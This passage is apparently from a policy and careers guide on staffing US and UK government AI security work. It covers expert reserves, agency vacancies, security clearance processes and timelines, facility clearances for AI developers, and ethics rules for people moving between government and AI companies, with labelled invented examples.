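Agencies can also appoint outside experts and consultants, including people from companies. They may give up federal pay and keep their company salary. But they can't do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in when it is short of staff. For example, an engineer at an AI developer could advise CISA on an unusual theft of model weights, but couldn't cover a vacant post there for a year.

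Industry 100 is simpler for a British company. Its employee needs a clearance and works part-time at the NCSC, while the company keeps paying the salary. This suits a security engineer who wants to stay at the company but see how the NCSC handles threats. It may also be a cheap way for a manager to find out whether the NCSC's advice is useful.

### The reserve of outside experts

NSPM-11 gave OPM until 3 October 2026 to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government who would help when needed. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the memorandum as establishing the reserve, but OPM could meet the deadline just by starting to plan it.

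Lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted in an alert carried by Mondaq that the memorandum doesn't explain how the government will create the reserve. It doesn't set a size, a budget or rates of pay. It also doesn't specify whether members would need clearances, or whether their employers would have to release them. It is unclear how far OPM has got, so it would be unwise to turn down another offer in the hope of joining.

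LawAI had proposed a much more detailed version seven months earlier. Its reserve would consist of experts the government had already vetted and cleared. They would train together, have job protection similar to military reservists', and serve for short periods as "special government employees", a status with lighter conflict-of-interest rules. The America First Policy Institute has suggested a "Tech Force Reserve" on similar terms, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year. It proposed $100 million to cover pay and clearances for a trial at the Defense Department.

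### The case for surge hiring

LawAI argues that the government needs a way to bring in experts within days or weeks when a crisis starts, for example after someone steals and spreads a frontier model's weights. Keeping enough of them on the permanent staff would be expensive, since 200 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, ten times what CAISI received in fiscal 2026. LawAI also points out that the people with the most current knowledge usually work at the companies building the models, and that the government can't know in advance which specialists it will need.

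LawAI's report draws on public information and interviews with people in government, industry, universities and non-profits. It compares ways of hiring by whom an agency could hire, how long it took, who paid, what work the person could do and which conflict-of-interest rules applied. LawAI considered only US citizens, because other people generally can't get clearances. It notes that most people in the United States with PhD-level AI skills were born abroad, and concludes that they are largely unable to help in a classified emergency. That conclusion is too strong, because many of them have become citizens.

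LawAI found that most of the expertise was outside government. Frontier companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers, while CAISSI had just over 20 staff in total. Interviewees said the government had no complete list of its own cleared AI security experts, and that agencies often didn't know what skills other agencies had. LawAI therefore wants each agency to list its own experts first, which would cost little and show how many outsiders the government needs.

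The report's summary gives a hiring time of three to six months for all the fast routes, but the detailed comparison supports that figure mainly for loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. LawAI thought that consultant appointments could be fast and that some other special appointments typically took weeks or months. Even a few weeks is a long time if a thief is already running the model, and outsiders without clearances would wait longer. LawAI proposes hiring and clearing people in advance and paying them only when the government calls them in.

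Even with the paperwork solved, employers may refuse to let people go. A university can end a staff loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act at any time, and a company under attack needs its own security staff. Conflicts of interest may be even harder to manage. If someone stole Anthropic's model weights, Anthropic would have good reason not to want an OpenAI engineer searching its servers, even one working for the government. Experts from federally funded research centres are a better first choice for such an investigation, because they don't work for a competitor and many already have clearances.

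### Vacancies in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 the NIST careers page still listed no openings in any of CAISSI's six teams. The best way in may be a research associateship with the Applied Systems team, through a National Academies programme that takes applications in February and August. That team's work is only loosely related to stopping theft.

Other agencies were recruiting earlier in the year. CISA advertised its GS-15 post from 27 May to 5 June. The NSA invited applications from former intelligence staff for three days in January (NSA, *Former Intelligence Community (IC) Professionals Job in Fort Meade, MD*, 2026) and for a week in June (NSA, *Former IC Professional Job in Fort Meade, MD*, 2026). Both agencies could therefore hire in the first half of 2026, but they may not be hiring now.

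The government-wide hiring freeze of 2025 exempted national security and public safety jobs. In October 2025 President Trump replaced it with a requirement that committees of senior officials approve most new hires, with similar exemptions. An exempt agency can still run out of money, and a government shutdown after 11 December would delay many appointments. Before resigning from another job, an applicant should ask whether the agency has approved and funded the post.

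### Common mistakes in applying

Good candidates can fail on details that have nothing to do with their ability. These are the easiest to avoid:

- **Sending a long résumé.** NIST reads only the first two pages. The relevant experience has to be there, with the month and year of each job and the hours worked each week.
- **Describing duties too vaguely.** "Responsible for security testing" doesn't show a year of specialised experience. "Found and exploited 12 flaws in a payment system, then briefed the board" is much better, if it's true.
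- **Mistaking interest for an application.** CAISSI has used a form for people who might like to work there, but NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist* warned that filling it in did not count as applying.
- **Leaving out documents.** Applicants for the CAISSI cyber post had to send transcripts, and anyone with a foreign degree needed an evaluation of it. They also had to select at least one "eligibility", the category under which they were applying.
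- **Letting a chatbot write the answers.** NIST asked four optional questions and required applicants to certify that they had answered in their own words, without AI or a consultant.
- **Talking about an intelligence application.** GCHQ asks applicants to tell almost nobody, so a post on social media about applying for an NCSC job would be a poor start.

The biggest mistake is to wait for one agency. CAISSI's cyber notice was open for two weeks and the NSA's AI engineer notice for five days, so someone who starts writing a résumé after seeing a notice may miss the deadline. But similar notices often reappear. The NSA sought specialists in machine learning security in August 2025 (NSA, *ARM*, 2025) and again from 18 February to 4 March 2026 (NSA, *Applied Research Mathematician / Machine Learning Security / Generative AI*, 2026). An applicant can set up alerts on USAJOBS, keep a two-page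 résumé ready, and apply to several agencies and companies at once. A clearance can take many months, so it is usually wise to stay in the current job until the agency confirms a start date.

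## Getting a security clearance and using it

In the United States and Britain, a government body or an approved company has to sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance, usually by offering them a job that involves classified information. The US levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Many intelligence posts require TS/SCI, a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, such as reports based on intercepted messages.

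### The US process

An intelligence agency first makes a conditional job offer, which becomes final only if the applicant passes vetting, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. After receiving the offer, the applicant completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, money, drugs and police records. Many questions go back seven or ten years, so it helps to collect old addresses and travel dates before the offer arrives.

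Some agencies, including the NSA, then require a polygraph test. The examiner measures signs such as pulse and sweating while asking about crime, illegal drugs, spying and false answers on the form. The US National Academies concluded in 2003 that the test was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees, but agencies still use it. Some agencies also require a psychological or medical examination.

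Investigators check credit and government records, confirm the applicant's jobs, degrees and addresses, and interview the applicant and their friends, neighbours and supervisors. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the government's background investigations.

Officials called adjudicators then decide the case under the 13 published guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4. They consider how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether it is likely to happen again, rather than adding up points.

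Vetting continues after the decision. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but DCSA stopped offering most of these reviews at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Automated checks now look for new information, such as an arrest, and alert security staff. Open investigations into these alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

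### How long it takes

The council, which oversees federal vetting, publishes figures for the whole executive branch. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported DCSA's separate figures for company staff.

| Measure, from start to decision | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Executive branch, fastest 90 per cent of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| The same, projected for April to June 2026 | 82 days | 146 days |
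| The government's target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Company staff, average of all cases, mid-2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Intelligence agencies, average for the full process | Not given | 9 to 12 months |

The company figures look much worse partly because they include the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret earlier in the year, but that figure also excluded the slowest cases, so the two figures aren't evidence that waits grew by 16 days.

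The official statistics also have errors. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that DCSA miscalculated some of its 2024 figures and that the official definition left out some time at the start of the process. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* points out that the council changed one quarter's Secret figure from 104 days to 92 without saying so. The council's Top Secret figure fell from 205 days to 148 in a single quarter, which is encouraging but may not last. DCSA's unfinished cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter.

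The council estimates that about 80 per cent of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data and the estimate includes jobs that involve no secrets. In spring 2026 a preliminary decision for high-risk posts, including those that need Top Secret clearance, took 24 days. But recruits can only start early if the agency has unclassified work for them. In September CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, equal to about a tenth of its staff at the end of 2025 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

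### What causes delay or refusal

Simple mistakes cause some of the delay. In spring 2026 investigators sent back 2.9 per cent of cases because of problems such as incomplete forms or missing fingerprints, and these took an average of 12.5 days to fix. More serious problems can lead to refusal, but the guidelines list circumstances that count in the applicant's favour.

| Problem | Why it worries adjudicators | What can help |
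|---|---|---|
| Foreign ties | A foreign government could put pressure on the applicant through relatives, a partner or property abroad | Strong ties to the United States; rare or casual contact; relatives with no link to their government |
| Drug use | It may show poor judgement and a willingness to break the law | Time since the last use; a change of habits; a signed promise not to use drugs again |
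| Debt | Someone short of money may be easier to bribe | A cause outside the applicant's control, such as illness or losing a job; steady repayments |
| False answers | Someone who lies on the form may also lie about handling secrets | Correcting the answer promptly, before an investigator raises it |

Lying is often a worse mistake than whatever the applicant wanted to hide. An applicant who admits to having used cannabis two years ago may well get a clearance. If they deny it and then admit it during the polygraph, the agency has to consider the lie as well as the drug use. A deliberate lie on the form is also a federal crime.

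Federal law bars agencies from clearing people who currently use illegal drugs, including cannabis in states that allow it. LawAI warns that the drug rules may exclude or discourage AI experts, especially in Silicon Valley. It suggests that agencies ask about drug use over a shorter period or grant more waivers to low-risk experts. This seems reasonable for past use, but applicants are better off stopping well before they apply than hoping for a waiver.

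AI researchers often have many foreign contacts, including former classmates and co-authors. The clearance form asks about close or continuing contacts, not everyone an applicant has met at a conference. Keeping a list of these contacts, with dates and employers, can save the investigator weeks of questions.

### How to appeal

An agency that refuses a clearance normally has to explain why in writing, as far as secrecy allows. The applicant can ask for the documents behind the decision, reply with evidence, and appeal to a panel. Employees of defence contractors can usually ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. The best evidence is specific, such as bank statements showing that the applicant has repaid a debt.

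Appeals have limits. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, US courts have generally refused to judge whether someone deserves a clearance. An intelligence agency can also withdraw a job offer because it considers the applicant unsuitable, without deciding on the clearance, and the applicant may then have nothing to appeal. Anyone who gets a rejection letter should check which decision the agency made.

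### An invented example: from offer to first day

A contractor that looks for intruders on government networks offers Hannah Cole, a fictional network engineer, a job that requires a Top Secret clearance. Her case takes the average time for company staff: 20 days to start, 97 days for the investigation and 126 days for the decision.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2027 | Cole accepts the offer, and the contractor starts her case |
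| 2 February | DCSA has her complete questionnaire and begins the investigation |
| March | An investigator interviews her and asks about her sister in Singapore and an old credit card debt |
| 10 May | The investigation ends |
| July | An adjudicator asks for proof that she has repaid the debt, and she sends it the next day |
| 13 September | DCSA finds her eligible, and she gives her employer two weeks' notice |
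| 27 September | On her first day she has a security briefing, signs a secrecy agreement and gets access |

Cole starts work 257 days after accepting the offer. If she had resigned in January, she might have had no income for more than eight months. She could have started in the spring if the contractor had given her unclassified work and DCSA had granted her an interim clearance.

The same offer at the NSA would probably have led to a decision between mid-October 2027 and mid-January 2028, based on the intelligence agencies' average. A manager who needs a new hire by the summer should therefore look for someone who already has a suitable clearance, or start recruiting the year before.

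### Security Check and Developed Vetting in Britain

A British Security Check lets someone work regularly with SECRET material, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. Developed Vetting allows regular access to TOP SECRET material and includes a long interview about the applicant's private life and finances. Both require a basic check of identity, work history and the right to work. Applicants normally need to have lived in Britain for several years, but non-citizens can often get a Security Check.

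UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the main provider, aims to complete 85 per cent of Security Checks within 25 days and 85 per cent of Developed Vetting within 95 days. It began missing these targets in 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In November 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that UKSV was meeting all its targets (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)). He said the same in April 2026 but declined to give the longest waits (Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026)), so applicants can't tell how long a difficult case might take. The intelligence agencies normally vet their own recruits, so these targets are a poor guide to the wait for an NCSC post.

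UKSV makes a recommendation, but the sponsoring department decides whether to grant the clearance and can attach conditions or require later follow-up. In 2026 there was a scandal when it emerged that the Foreign Office had granted Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson, the former ambassador to Washington, against UKSV's advice, according to Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson's vetting decision raises concerns* (2026). The government had already ordered a review of the vetting system, according to the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime*.

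Existing staff and contractors who lose or fail to get a clearance can usually appeal within their organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel. Job applicants can't use the panel, but they can ask UKSV for the personal information it holds about them, which may help them find a factual mistake.

### Moving a clearance, and losing it

A US clearance has two parts, eligibility and access. Eligibility is the decision that someone can be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Access is permission to see particular material for a particular job, and it ends when the person leaves that job. Eligibility can stay on record, so another employer may be able to use it.

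Agencies are generally supposed to accept each other's clearance decisions, but they can ask for more if the new job requires a polygraph or the last investigation is too old. DCSA takes up to two days to approve transfers within the Defense Department. Intelligence agencies warn that an existing clearance may not speed up their process, though they may reuse an investigation from the past seven years. A CISA analyst with a Top Secret clearance could therefore still wait months to join the NSA.

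An unresolved alert can also stop a transfer. Company representatives complained to DCSA that staff still doing cleared work couldn't move to another contract while an alert was open, and that there was no deadline for resolving it. Before resigning, a cleared employee can ask the new employer's security officer to confirm that the transfer will go through.

A private employer can take over someone's clearance only if the company is approved for classified work and the new job requires access. Otherwise, the person's eligibility goes unused and, under a long-standing rule, lapses after about two years. For example, an NSA analyst who leaves on 1 March 2027 for an AI developer without that approval might need a new investigation to return after 1 March 2029. An active clearance helps applicants because some employers, such as NIST for its cyber specialist post, won't wait for a new hire to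 get one.

### What a developer needs to read classified warnings

A developer normally needs a facility clearance to read a classified warning, even if it has hired someone from the NSA. This clearance is an official decision that the company may handle classified information up to a given level. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs classified information for a specific contract, according to National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*.

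Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to send its documents, including a chart of who owns the company, a security agreement with the government, a form on foreign interests and a list of key managers. DCSA also examines parent companies and major investors. The company's top manager and security officer need personal clearances, so they normally have to be US citizens.

AI developers need enormous amounts of money, and some of it comes from abroad. OpenAI's investors, for example, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Foreign investment doesn't automatically prevent a company from getting a facility clearance, but the company may have to keep the investor away from classified work or appoint government-approved directors. A young developer that expects to seek a clearance should consider this before giving a foreign investor a board seat.

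The company also needs somewhere to read and keep classified documents. Compartmented intelligence requires a specially approved room, with controls on entry, sound and electronic devices. A company without one can send cleared staff to a government office. Sending them there is cheaper but a serious drawback during an intrusion, when an engineer may need to compare a classified report with the company's logs.

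| Way of receiving a warning | What the developer needs | What its staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classified documents at the company | Facility clearance, cleared staff and an approved room | Consult the documents whenever they need them |
| Classified documents at a government office | Cleared staff and, usually, a facility clearance | Read the documents there, but not take them away |
| One-off briefing | An agency willing to grant temporary access, and a signed secrecy agreement | Hear about one threat, but not repeat the classified details |
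| Unclassified version | No clearance | Share it with every engineer who needs it, within any sharing limits |

One-off briefings are useful in an emergency. Homeland Security has given them to election officials, and it also clears selected people at critical infrastructure companies. But if a developer's chief executive learns in a briefing that a foreign group is inside the company's network, she can't give her engineers the classified details, so they need an unclassified version.

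The sponsorship rule suits companies that sell to the government better than companies that need its warnings. Even sellers may need classified information to compete for the contract that would justify a clearance, which Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) calls a "catch-22". On 24 September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened CLASS ACT, a three-year pilot that lets selected companies seek a Top Secret facility clearance before they have such a contract. The pilot started with technology for countering drones at sea, not AI. A version for frontier AI developers, with protection from state threats as the reason for access, would help companies that need the government's warnings but don't sell to it.

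### Developers with cleared staff or classified work

Several developers have announced that they have cleared staff or that agencies use their models for classified work:

- OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where cleared OpenAI researchers would advise on safety. In February 2026 it announced an agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks, with cleared engineers and safety researchers involved.
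- Anthropic let US nuclear security officials test Claude in a Top Secret setting in 2024. The next year it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work with classified information.
- Google offers Gemini on an isolated cloud system that the government has approved for Secret and Top Secret work.
- xAI advertised help from cleared engineers when it launched its government service in July 2025.

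These announcements are mostly about selling to the government or testing models with it. They don't show that the people who defend the developers' own networks can read classified warnings. A cleared engineer who installs a model for the army isn't automatically allowed to see a report about hackers targeting her employer, because access depends on what her job requires. Someone considering a security job at a developer could ask how many people on the team have active clearances, where they read classified material and when an agency last briefed them.

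### Whether to vet more AI researchers

Some proposals would extend government-style vetting to many more people at AI developers. The SL5 task force would have companies screen staff themselves, using its five grades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that protecting the most advanced AI from states would eventually require security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and strict limits on who knows what. NSPM-11 goes less far, letting agencies help willing companies with vetting.

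The government could probably handle the extra applicants. A GAO official told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the government relies on more than four million cleared people, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. If developers sent 5,000 employees for vetting at once, they would add only about 3 per cent to DCSA's 152,000 unfinished cases.

Nationality is the bigger obstacle, because US clearances are generally only for citizens. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. Where someone studied doesn't establish their citizenship, but requiring clearances for all research staff would probably force developers to remove many of their best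 people.

Those people might then work for a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his US clearance in 1950 during the search for communists. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile development. Developers also can't just adopt a citizens-only rule on their own. US law generally stops employers from rejecting refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship.

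Supporters of wider vetting can reply that a developer can screen foreign researchers without a clearance by checking their work history, finances and outside jobs, and that agencies can help without giving them access to secrets. However, US officials can't easily check records in China or get an honest reference from a former employer there. The government can also give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to material classified up to Secret, but only in exceptional cases.

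Neither citizenship nor a clearance guarantees loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets from Los Alamos, was a British citizen whom British officials had cleared. HM Government's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) accepts that personnel checks "cannot provide guarantees". The timing of checks also matters. A check before hiring would probably have missed Ding, who started copying Google's files about three years after Google hired him.

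The most practical compromise is to vet people according to what they can access. If only 40 of a developer's 2,000 employees can copy the model weights, the company can screen those 40 closely and require two of them to approve any transfer, without asking where the other 1,960 were born. This works less well for training methods, because hundreds of researchers may need to know an important technique to do their jobs.

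## Moving between government and AI company security teams

US officials can usually take a job at an AI developer, but the law limits what they may do for it. People moving from a developer into government often have to give up or sell shares. For senior posts, they may also need political approval, as Collin Burns found when he lost the top job at CAISI after four days.

### Who has moved

Former officials who work at an AI developer may protect its systems or deal with governments on its behalf. Hiring them to deal with governments is weak evidence of how well the company can keep out spies.

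| Person | Left | Joined | Kind of work | What they brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | NSA, as director | OpenAI's board, June 2024 | Security oversight | Nearly six years running the NSA and Cyber Command |
| Dane Stuckey | Palantir, after earlier government and intelligence work | OpenAI, as head of information security, October 2024 | Security | Digital forensics and incident response |
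| Bryan Vorndran | FBI, as head of its Cyber Division | Microsoft, 2025 | Security | Experience of investigating major intrusions |
| Sasha Baker | Defense Department | OpenAI, 2024 | Policy | Knowledge of how the Pentagon makes decisions |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Anthropic, 2025 | Policy | Work on technology competition with China |
| Dean Ball | White House, as an AI adviser | OpenAI, 2026 | Policy | A hand in writing the AI Action Plan |
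| Paul Christiano | OpenAI in 2021, then a research non-profit | US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI, April 2024 | Model testing | Research on training models with human feedback |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | AISI, 2024 | Safety research | Experience at two frontier developers |

Nakasone joined OpenAI's board about four months after he left the NSA, where he had set up the AI Security Center. He sits on the board's safety and security committee, which has had the power to delay a model's release since September 2024. Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked its secrets, called the appointment a "calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on Earth" and told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. There is no public evidence that Nakasone has helped the NSA get data from OpenAI. A board member can ask whether the company is ready for an attack by a state and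 press for money to prepare, but other people do the daily security work.

Ball's move, which Bellan reported in *OpenAI Is Bringing On Some Big Guns*, is clearly about policy. Logan Graham's is harder to classify. He advised British prime minister Boris Johnson on science and technology policy and now leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to Willison (2026), in *"They screwed us"*, Graham was one of three staff who went to meet the Commerce Department in June 2026, after the US government restricted Anthropic's models. The other two were also technical staff.

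Moves from GCHQ and CISA are harder to find. Ian Levy, technical director of the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, left in 2022 and joined Amazon, which trains its own models. Jack Cable, a technical adviser at CISA, left in January 2025 and co-founded Corridor, a start-up that secures software written with AI. Junior analysts who change jobs rarely make the news, and intelligence agencies seldom name them, so the public cases over-represent famous people and policy jobs.

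Christiano's appointment met resistance too. VentureBeat reported in March 2024 that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. He got the job anyway, and Transformer still listed him as the centre's head of AI safety in summer 2026.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

Burns is a machine learning researcher who worked at OpenAI and, from December 2024, at Anthropic. His best-known papers are about how to find out what a language model has learned when its answers may be false, and how weaker supervisors can train a stronger model. The Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead CAISI.

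On 27 February the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the department could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By April the two sides were in court.

Mitchell (2026) reported on 23 April, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had picked Chris Fall instead of Burns. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but gave no reason for the change. According to Hansen of MeriTalk, the Washington Post then reported that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

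| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The department chose Burns, then changed its mind | A Commerce official | Confirmed, without a reason |
| Fall got the job instead | Commerce and NIST spokespeople | Confirmed |
| Burns was still completing the joining process | Mitchell's sources | Reported; other accounts say he had been director for four days |
| The White House stepped in to remove him | The Washington Post and Transformer | Reported, not confirmed |
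| His work at Anthropic was the reason | The Washington Post; Transformer says it was part of the reason | Reported, not confirmed |

The Anthropic explanation is plausible given the dispute, but it is odd that the White House noticed so late, since Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic. The department most likely appointed him without clearing the choice with the right people at the White House. The White House also seems to have objected to Anthropic rather than to AI companies in general, since Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his post.

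Fall came from MITRE, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, and had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, but a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, July 2026). The department hadn't mentioned this in April, when it announced him as "the next Director".

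In August Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify both departures. Khanna (2026) wrote that "many believe" hostility to Anthropic drove Burns's removal, which fairly describes the evidence. He also treated Fall's departure as forced by the White House, but less evidence supports that.

No conflict-of-interest rule required Burns to leave. He could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, though that would have been awkward for the head of a centre that tests its models. Anyone offered a senior post should ask whether both the department and the White House have approved the appointment before resigning from another job. An engineer in a career post faces less of this risk.

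### Leaving government: the first conversation

The US rules start to apply long before a job offer. Officials are "seeking employment" once they send a company a résumé or give a recruiter any answer except a refusal, even if they only ask the recruiter to try again in a few months. From then on, they must stay out of government matters that would directly affect the company's finances. Working on such a matter while negotiating for the job can be a crime.

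Senior officials who file public financial disclosures must also tell their ethics office in writing within three business days of starting job negotiations. Under a separate law, an official who awarded or managed a contract worth more than $10 million may be unable to accept pay from the contractor for a year. This could affect someone who bought AI models for the Pentagon, but would rarely affect a threat analyst.

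### Contact with former colleagues

After the move, the main federal law restricts attempts to influence the government on the new employer's behalf:

- **For as long as the matter lasts**, former officials may not contact the government about a specific case, contract or agreement they worked on substantially.
- **For two years**, they may not do so about specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year, even if their staff did all the work.
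- **For one year**, former senior officials may not ask their old agency for any official action.

The one-year rule depends partly on pay, and the threshold was about $197,220 in 2026. A specialist earning $197,200, the top salary in the CAISSI and NSA notices, would seem to fall just below it. A stricter rule bars retired three- and four-star officers from lobbying the Defense Department, or helping others do so behind the scenes, for two years. This rule applied to Nakasone when he joined OpenAI's board.

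The law does not restrict most former officials from working behind the scenes. A former official can write the company's proposal and explain which office will read it, as long as somebody else sends it. Critics reasonably call this a loophole. It is also useful for security work, because teaching a company's engineers how the government handles an intrusion requires no contact with the government.

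### Secrecy for life

Everyone who receives a US clearance signs an agreement to protect classified information, which still binds them after they leave. NSA staff must also submit anything they write about their work, including articles, talks and résumés, for review before showing it to outsiders. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government had not claimed that the book contained secrets.

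British law is just as strict about disclosure. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, former GCHQ and MI5 staff commit a crime if they reveal anything about their intelligence work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm.

People can take their general skills with them. A former analyst can tell a developer to fix its remote-login software quickly, because any competent adviser would. But she can't add that a particular foreign group plans to attack it if she knows that only from intercepted messages.

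### An invented example: an official leaves for a developer

Ruth Calder, an invented NSA employee, manages a threat-sharing agreement with Larkfield, an equally invented AI developer. She is below the senior level.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Larkfield's security chief asks whether she would consider a job. She replies that she is interested |
| 5 January | She tells her manager and an ethics lawyer, and hands the Larkfield agreement to a colleague |
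| 18 January | The NSA approves her résumé, and she sends it |
| 1 February | Larkfield makes an offer |
| 26 February | She leaves the NSA |
| 1 March | She starts at Larkfield |

In April, Calder wants the NSA to send Larkfield more warnings under the agreement. Because she managed the agreement, she can never make that request herself, so a colleague has to call. In her last year at the NSA, another team she supervised was negotiating a separate software-testing deal with Larkfield. She can't contact the government to influence that deal until 26 February 2029. If Larkfield has a new idea in May that is unrelated to either, she can call her old office about it the same day.

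Larkfield would be wise to get the ethics lawyer's advice in writing before she starts. If it hires her mainly for her NSA contacts, it may find that she can't make the calls it wants.

### Entering government with shares

A federal employee may not work on a matter that directly affects their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Small holdings in listed companies are exempt, normally up to $15,000 when the matter involves the company, but shares in a private company are not. An engineer who keeps even a few shares in a private developer may therefore have to stay out of every test of its models, and possibly out of tests of a rival's models if the results would affect the developer's value.

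Selling private shares can be hard because the company often decides who may buy them. Anthropic cracked down on resales of its shares in May 2026, according to RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?* (2026). An employee who can't sell in time may have to stay out of the work or ask the agency for a waiver.

Government employees who must sell investments can postpone capital gains tax if the Office of Government Ethics issues them a certificate of divestiture and they put the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. They must already work for the government and have the certificate before selling, so someone who sells everything before their first day can't postpone the tax.

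Even if they sell their company stock, new officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer for a year after leaving it, unless an ethics official approves. The developer also can't top up a regular employee's federal salary.

Special government employees, whose temporary status LawAI wants for its reserve, have more freedom. Steve Davis remained chief executive of the Boring Company while he worked on the administration's cost-cutting drive, according to Fortune (2025), which says such staff can work up to 130 days a year. David Sacks left his role as White House AI adviser in March 2026 because he had reached the time limit for this status, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar Sacks to step down, moves to advisory role* (2026). But special government employees still can't work on matters that affect their own employer. An AI developer's engineer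 who served part-time could help CISA with a break-in at a power company more easily than with one at the developer or its rivals.

### An invented example: an engineer with unvested shares

Few people can afford to give up unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay until a set date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, told Axios that he left two months before any of his would have vested (*Scoop*, September 2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

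Sam Whitlock, an invented security engineer at Larkfield, has an offer to start at CAISSI on 1 March 2027. He owns 4,000 shares worth $50 each. Another 3,000 are unvested, and 1,000 of those vest on 1 April.

| Choice | Unvested shares he gives up | Limit on work involving Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Start on 1 March | 3,000, worth $150,000 | One year |
| Start on 5 April | 2,000, worth $100,000 | One year |
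| Start on 1 March, with 1,000 shares from Larkfield as a parting favour | 2,000, worth $100,000 | Two years |

If an employer that knows about the government job pays someone more than $10,000 outside its normal benefits, that person must, once in government, stay out of matters involving the employer for two years. Whitlock would therefore do better to decline the favour and ask CAISSI for a start date five weeks later.

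He then has to deal with his 4,000 shares. They were worth $20 each when he received them, so selling would bring a gain of $120,000. At a federal tax rate of 15 per cent, a certificate would let him postpone $18,000 in tax. Larkfield is private, so he also needs its permission to sell. He should ask for it before accepting the job, while he still has some bargaining power.

Even if all this goes well, CAISSI gets an expert on Larkfield who can't test Larkfield's models for a year. He can still work on other developers' models and on general guidance. The manager of a team of about 30 might reasonably prefer an equally good candidate from a university.

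### The British rules

Britain relies less on criminal law. Under the Business Appointment Rules, a departing civil servant may need approval before taking an outside job. The rules generally apply for two years after senior officials leave and one year after others do. The government can impose a waiting period, ban lobbying for a time, or keep the person away from contracts with their old department.

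In October 2025, the government abolished the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which had advised on the most senior cases. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving former ministers. Departments still decide all other cases, so an AISI tester with an offer from a developer would normally apply to the institute's parent department for approval.

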